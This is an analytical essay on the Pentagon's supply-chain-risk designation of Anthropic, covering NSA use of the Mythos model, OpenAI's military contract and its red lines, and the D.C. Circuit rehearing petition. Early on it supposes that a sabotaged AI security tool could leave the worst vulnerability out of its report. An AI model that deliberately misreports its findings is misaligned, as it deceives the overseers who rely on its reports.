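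Michael justified using a blacklisted company's model by saying that Mythos was "sort of a different category." He said Anthropic would not be a vendor to the Pentagon, but the whole government had to learn what such a model could do and use it to fix weaknesses. The distinction makes sense if the Pentagon's worry is that Claude will refuse, because people may die if a model refuses to help with missile defense, whereas a refusal to attack a test network only delays the testers.

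The distinction makes much less sense if the worry is sabotage. A tool that searches classified networks for weaknesses collects the information an enemy would most want, and a sabotaged one could leave the worst weakness out of its report. An agency that thought Anthropic was hostile would be unlikely to choose its model for this job. The NSA's use of Mythos is therefore some evidence that the government did not believe the harshest claim in Michael's March memorandum. According to the BBC, President Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week after the D.C. Circuit's ruling and called him "fantastic." That also doesn't suggest fear of sabotage.

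Access outside the Pentagon has grown since then. On November 30 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive US work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says that some organizations in the company's limited-access program reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. It also says that one analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, reviewed eight systems in twelve days, a job the firm says would normally take a larger team several months. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and from one of its customers.

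Anthropic did not name the Pentagon among the users, and Michael's statements leave the department's position unclear. In October he said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products." When CNBC asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," which does not rule out cyber testing.

The new service also accepts data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for military technology, and many of the companies that hold such data are defense contractors. The designation keeps them from using Mythos on Pentagon work, where a break-in could do the most damage to the military. So the harm the officials warn about probably falls more on contractors than on the NSA. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned in the spring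 that a long feud with Anthropic could become "a massive liability." For now the feud looks more like an inconvenience, because most of the government has found ways around it.

### Are the two refused uses lawful?

According to Vincent, the officials complain that the Pentagon has not justified either of the uses Anthropic refused. The Pentagon has said since February that it seeks neither. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the Pentagon's account. When he announced that his company prohibits mass surveillance and insists on human responsibility for the use of force, he wrote that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles." The Intercept (2026), which quotes him, warns readers not to expect proof.

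The officials and the spokesman treat mass surveillance of Americans as unlawful. If they are right, the "all lawful uses" term already forbids it, and Anthropic's restriction adds very little. But Amodei refused that term because US law permits some domestic surveillance (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

American law partly supports him. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information from apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy such data for intelligence purposes. Purchased location records reveal little until somebody studies them, and a shortage of analysts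 used to limit how many people an agency could follow. A model that can read millions of records removes that limit without any change in the law.

So the officials' question about need is more useful than their question about lawfulness. The Pentagon could probably do some things legally that most people would call mass surveillance. If it doesn't want to do them, it would lose little by promising not to, and it has never said publicly what lawful work the restriction would have blocked. Its best answer is that it isn't always clear what counts as mass surveillance. An agency tracking a foreign spy network may have to sort through a lot of Americans' data, and it would not want a supplier to decide when that becomes mass surveillance.

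The Pentagon last revised its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the main requirement is that the weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Users must also follow the law of war, and a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. When the revision appeared, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not ban any particular weapon.

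Human judgment can be "appropriate" without a person approving every shot. The Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can fire at incoming missiles by itself once a crew has switched it to automatic. The Pentagon can therefore truthfully deny any interest in weapons without human involvement and still want weapons that choose their own targets after a human turns them on. Michael told All-In that he needed a supplier that would "work with me on autonomous," which suggests he wanted something of this kind. Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so Anthropic and the Pentagon may not have been arguing about the same thing.

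The officials are somewhat unfair to complain that the Pentagon has not reconciled such weapons with international law, because the directive is a public attempt to do so. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and a weapon that can do this reliably may be lawful. But the Pentagon has not shown that a weapon guided by a large language model can.

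If the directive works as written, Anthropic's weapons restriction would have had little effect for now, because a system built on an unreliable model should fail the Pentagon's own tests. The restriction would matter if the Pentagon weakened those tests, since a promise to follow its policy on autonomy would then offer less protection. That became more plausible on June 5, when President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision would shorten testing or reduce human control. The 90 days ended in early September.

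### Will developers drop their safeguards?

The agreement OpenAI reached with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed is the best evidence against the officials' warning, quoted by MeriTalk, about "any safeguard DOD dislikes."

OpenAI accepted the contested phrase in its contract, which lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes," consistent with the law and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols," according to the language it published. But OpenAI (2026) also announced three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

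OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains how the company plans to enforce its limits on how the models are used. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, where a weapon might use them without a connection. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the models and can update the classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. It also refused to supply a version without safety training.

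This arrangement gives OpenAI more practical control over a running system than Anthropic seems to have had. OpenAI says it can check whether anyone has crossed a red line, while Anthropic could neither monitor nor change Claude after delivery. If the Pentagon objected to any supplier being able to interrupt its work, it should have been more worried about this contract. It accepted the contract anyway, which suggests that it will tolerate safeguards from a supplier that concedes that the law sets the limits. The officials' phrase "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may be accurate, but it implies that the Pentagon objects to more safeguards than it has so far.

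That is only slightly reassuring. OpenAI made its agreement before Hegseth signed the designation and long before the D.C. Circuit upheld it, so the agreement can't show how companies will bargain now. One contract is also weak evidence about eight suppliers. Some people at OpenAI doubted that their company had been careful enough. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned in March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got," Ma reports. OpenAI also told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

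Developers will more likely keep their safeguards but avoid claiming a contractual right to refuse. This could be worse for the military. Commanders can learn from a contract what the model will not do, but a restriction that exists only in training or in a filter may surprise them, which is what Michael said he feared. Companies that want to avoid a public argument have a reason to put restrictions there instead of in the contract.

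OpenAI's contract may lead to the same dispute. The company says the agreement refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today," so that later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. drew337494 quotes this assurance in *Perfectly Transparent* and is unsure how well it would hold. Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 about three months after the agreement. If the new version allows something the 2023 version did not, and OpenAI holds the Pentagon to the old one, the company will be refusing the military a lawful use of its model, just as Anthropic did.

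## Will the full court rehear the case?

As of December 5, 2026, the D.C. Circuit had not announced a decision on Anthropic's petition. The company petitioned on October 13 and the government responded on November 18, so the judges could rule at any time. They reject nearly all such petitions, but this one has a better chance than most.

### How the judges decide

Anthropic asked for both kinds of rehearing available to a losing party under Rule 40 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. Panel rehearing would send the case back to Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson to correct any points of law or fact they had overlooked. Anthropic could win that way only if Katsas or Rao changed their vote. But panels do sometimes narrow an opinion at this stage, which can persuade the court's other judges to let the rest of it stand.

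Rehearing en banc requires the votes of a majority of the active judges who have no conflict of interest. The D.C. Circuit's October 2025 order in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* lists 11 active judges. If the membership hasn't changed, Anthropic needs six votes. Federal law disqualifies a judge who owns even one share in a party, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19. If one judge had to withdraw, the company would still need six of the remaining ten votes.

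Every active judge receives the petition, and any of them can call for a vote, but often none does. The D.C. Circuit denied rehearing in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a copyright case about an image made by AI, because no judge had asked for a vote.

Under Rule 40, the other side may respond to a petition only if the court asks it to, and the court ordinarily won't grant a petition without first requesting a response. The government filed a response in November, which implies that the court requested one. This is a good sign for Anthropic, but only a mild one, because courts request many more responses than they grant rehearings.

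The rule says that rehearing en banc "is not favored" and lists four grounds for it. The first three apply when the panel's decision conflicts with decisions of the Supreme Court, earlier decisions of the same court, or decisions of another federal appeals court. The fourth applies when the case raises a question of exceptional importance. A petition normally has to meet at least one of these grounds, but the judges may still deny a petition that does.

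### The court's record

In most years, the full D.C. Circuit rehears no more than a few cases, out of roughly a thousand new appeals. In the first week of December 2026, it let stand rulings both for and against the administration. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that on December 2 the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. Goldberg (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* that two days later the court refused to reconsider a decision against the Energy Department.

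The most encouraging recent example for Anthropic is the case over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) attempt to dismiss more than 1,400 workers. A divided panel sided with the administration in August 2025, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. On December 17 the full court agreed to rehear the case. The law firm Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025) describes the order, which vacated the panel opinion, kept most of the trial court's protection for the workers in place, and scheduled argument for February 24, 2026.

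Democratic presidents appointed seven of the 11 judges on the October 2025 list. Barack Obama appointed Srinivasan, Millett, Pillard and Wilkins, and Joe Biden appointed Childs, Pan and Garcia. Donald Trump appointed Katsas, Rao and Walker, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. If the judges voted by the party of the president who appointed them, Anthropic would have seven votes, or eight if Henderson also sided with it.

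Counting judges by the party of the president who appointed them has sometimes predicted the result. In April 2025 the full court voted 7–4, exactly along these lines, to reinstate two officials whom Trump had fired from independent agencies. But if party decided every vote, the deportation ruling would not have survived on December 2. As Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026) points out, Republican presidents appointed all three members of Anthropic's panel, and the panel still split. The judges also vote on whether the case is worth the whole court's time, so a judge who thinks the panel was wrong can still vote no.

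All seven Democratic appointees did this in January 2025, in *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*. A panel had unanimously ruled against the government over sightseeing flights above national parks near San Francisco. Two of the three judges, one of them Henderson, also said that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality had no power to issue binding regulations. No party had raised that question, and every party, including the winners, asked the full court to rehear it.

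The court refused to rehear that case. Chief Judge Srinivasan, joined by six other judges, explained that the passage about the council was unnecessary to the result. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, and later panels need not follow them. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Reconsider Decision Concluding CEQ Lacks Authority*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicted that the court would probably disregard the passage the next time the question came up. A majority of the judges thus weakened a ruling they disliked without rehearing the case.

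They had a model for this. In *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010), a panel said the international law of war did not limit the president's power to detain a man held at Guantánamo. Seven judges, including Henderson, agreed to deny rehearing because the panel had not needed to decide that question.

Anthropic's case would be much harder to treat the same way. The majority upheld the designation because it read "otherwise manipulate" to cover a supplier that openly limits its product. If that reading is wrong, the designation is invalid, so the reading isn't dicta. Judges who think Katsas misread the statute will have to rehear the case or accept his reading as the law of their court. That gives them a stronger reason to vote for rehearing than they had in *Marin Audubon*.

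Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. In 2020 it voted 8–2 to undo a panel's order ending the prosecution of Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. A George W. Bush appointee joined the majority, and Henderson and Rao dissented. But three reversals in eight years is a small number, and it leaves out the rulings for the executive that the court let stand. Those now include the deportation ruling, which the court let stand 12 days after Morse wrote.

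### Anthropic's four questions

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the petition. Anthropic claims both a conflict with precedent and exceptional importance, and it raises four questions:

1. Does FASCSA require hostility or a bad motive? Anthropic says that without such a requirement the defense secretary has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.
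2. Could the panel excuse the Pentagon's failure to hear from Anthropic first as a harmless error?
3. Did the Constitution require notice and a chance to respond before the designation? Anthropic argues that it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations."
4. Did the majority overlook direct evidence that the Pentagon was retaliating for speech?

Appeals courts rehear cases partly to keep their own decisions consistent. The due process question fits that reason for rehearing best, because Anthropic can point to D.C. Circuit decisions that required notice before national security designations.

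The argument for rehearing the question of FASCSA's meaning has to rest on the question's importance, because there are hardly any earlier decisions for the ruling to contradict. In April the panel found "no judicial precedent shedding much light" on the case, as Lee and colleagues report. The lack of precedent also means that Katsas's opinion will govern the subject from the start.

The free speech question is probably the weakest ground for rehearing, even though Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on it. The two courts disagree mostly about why Hegseth acted, and a full court rarely rehears a case just to reweigh the evidence. Anthropic also cites the conflict with Lin's judgment, but she is a trial judge, and the only conflicts Rule 40 lists are with decisions of appeals courts and the Supreme Court. The company might do better to argue that the majority made it prove too much about Hegseth's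 motive, because that legal error would affect other contractors' cases.

### "No other court"

The former officials also make the procedural argument that no other court can revisit the panel's ruling. They are nearly right. The panel's opinion notes that 41 U.S.C. § 1327 bars judicial review elsewhere, but the statute still allows review by the Supreme Court.

The argument is still a good one because of how the Supreme Court chooses cases. The Court receives about 4,000 petitions a year and hears about 60. It often waits until appeals courts in different parts of the country have disagreed about a law, which shows that the question is difficult and gives the justices several opinions to compare. That can't happen with Section 4713, because no other appeals court will have the chance to decide the question, even if the panel made a mistake.

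Exclusive jurisdiction cannot be enough by itself to justify rehearing, though. Congress also sends the D.C. Circuit challenges to nationwide air pollution rules and to the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations, and the full court does not rehear all of those. The officials' argument also depends on the facts that the panel was interpreting this law for the first time and that its interpretation affects a large group of technology suppliers.

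### The case against rehearing

The government told the full court on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026). The case's unusual facts partly support this argument, and judges who see the case as a review of one official's decision could reasonably decline to rehear it.

But the definition Katsas adopted does not depend on those facts, and the government keeps finding uses for the statute. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes supply-chain powers as an increasingly important tool for the government. The government issued its orders against DeepSeek under a different section of FASCSA, but both sections use the same definition of supply-chain risk. Katsas's reading therefore also affects orders that can exclude a company from many agencies at once.

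Eight days before the government responded, Foretek (2026) reported that a Trump-aligned think tank had filed a brief against rehearing. The think tank is apparently the America First Policy Institute. Its brief cites Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI, which may help defend Hegseth's decision but are an odd reason to refuse rehearing. If the technology is that dangerous, the question of when the government may exclude the companies that make it is more important.

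The government could make a more practical argument, that events are overtaking the case. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work. The department also has to review the designation by about March 2027. In the deportation case, four judges wrote that the government's disclosures about its policy had overtaken the facts behind the panel's ruling, and the court still did not rehear the case. Some judges may prefer to wait for a FASCSA case with a more settled record. They could wait a long time, since few suppliers can afford to litigate against their largest customer for months.

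Doubts about jurisdiction may also make rehearing less likely. In April the panel asked both sides whether § 1327 gave it jurisdiction, and whether the Pentagon had yet taken any specific procurement action against Anthropic. The panel went on to decide the case, so it evidently concluded that it had jurisdiction. But a judge who still had doubts might not want to use this case to settle the meaning of the statute.

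The full court could realistically rehear the case, and the chance may be close to even. It helps Anthropic that the panel was split, that no other appeals court can correct a mistake, and that the court appears to have asked for a response. The court's usual reluctance to rehear cases and the deportation ruling count against Anthropic.

### If the court says yes

Granting a rehearing would not lift the Pentagon's FASCSA designation of Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's local rules, it would cancel the panel's judgment, leaving Anthropic's challenge undecided, as it was in the summer. The panel's opinion would ordinarily stand, although the court can cancel that too, as it did in the CFPB case. The workers in that case were better placed than Anthropic, which never won a suspension of its designation. A trial judge had already protected the workers, and the full court could keep that protection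 in effect.

Anthropic could ask the full court to suspend the designation. The government would probably argue, as the Justice Department did in the spring, that § 1327 does not expressly authorize the court to do so. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* describes that argument. The panel avoided the question. The argument is not obviously right, because appeals courts have traditionally been able to pause a government order while they review it. The Supreme Court relied on that tradition in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case, and was reluctant to assume that Congress had taken the power away.

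The April panel worried about interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. That concern should weigh less if the Pentagon has finished replacing Claude, since a suspension would not force it to buy Claude again. The suspension would mainly let contractors use Claude on defense work while the case continued.

If the full court follows the CFPB schedule, it would hear argument about ten weeks after granting rehearing, which suggests the spring of 2027. The judges could take up all four questions or only some. If they adopted Henderson's reading of FASCSA, they would not need to decide whether Hegseth meant to punish the company. A decision on due process alone would probably let the Pentagon try again with better procedure.

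Granting rehearing would also stop the Pentagon from citing a judgment that upholds the designation, though the designation itself would remain. On November 20, according to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that "a federal appeals court has confirmed that."

### If the court says no

The court can deny a petition without giving reasons. In December 2025 it used a one-page order to reject a petition from Pauline Newman, a 98-year-old federal judge challenging her suspension from new cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Rejects Newman’s En Banc Petition in Suspension Case* (2025). A similar order in Anthropic's case would leave the designation and Katsas's opinion in force. It would not mean that a majority agreed with him, since judges vote against rehearing for many reasons.

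Individual judges can also publish their views. A dissent from a denial of rehearing, especially one that several judges signed, would help Anthropic persuade the Supreme Court that the question is serious. Judges who voted against rehearing could explain that they understood the ruling narrowly, for example as depending on Claude's past refusals and the war. Later panels would not have to follow that explanation, but lawyers for the next company in a similar case would quote it.

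After a denial, Anthropic would have 90 days to petition the Supreme Court, which takes a case if four of the nine justices agree. The Court would probably not hear argument before its next term begins in October 2027. The justices sometimes take important cases even when lower courts have not disagreed with each other, and here they would gain nothing by waiting for a disagreement over Section 4713.

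The justices might wait for the California case instead. If the government challenges Lin's final judgment and the Ninth Circuit affirms her finding of retaliation, two appeals courts will have disagreed about the motive behind two designations that Hegseth signed on the same day. That conflict would be unusually visible, but the justices could still see it as a disagreement about facts.

The Pentagon could end the litigation at any point by withdrawing the designation, perhaps as part of a new agreement with Anthropic, though Michael's November interview doesn't suggest that it plans to. If it did, the courts might dismiss the case as moot, and Anthropic would probably ask them to vacate the panel's ruling too. That request would matter more to other contractors than to Anthropic. With a new agreement, Anthropic could accept Katsas's opinion, but the next supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon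 would still have to overcome it.

The FASCSA designation and Lin's judgment against the government's other measures both stay in force until one of these things happens. Steptoe expects the Pentagon to press contractors harder to remove Anthropic's products, and a pending petition gives contractors no legal excuse to delay.
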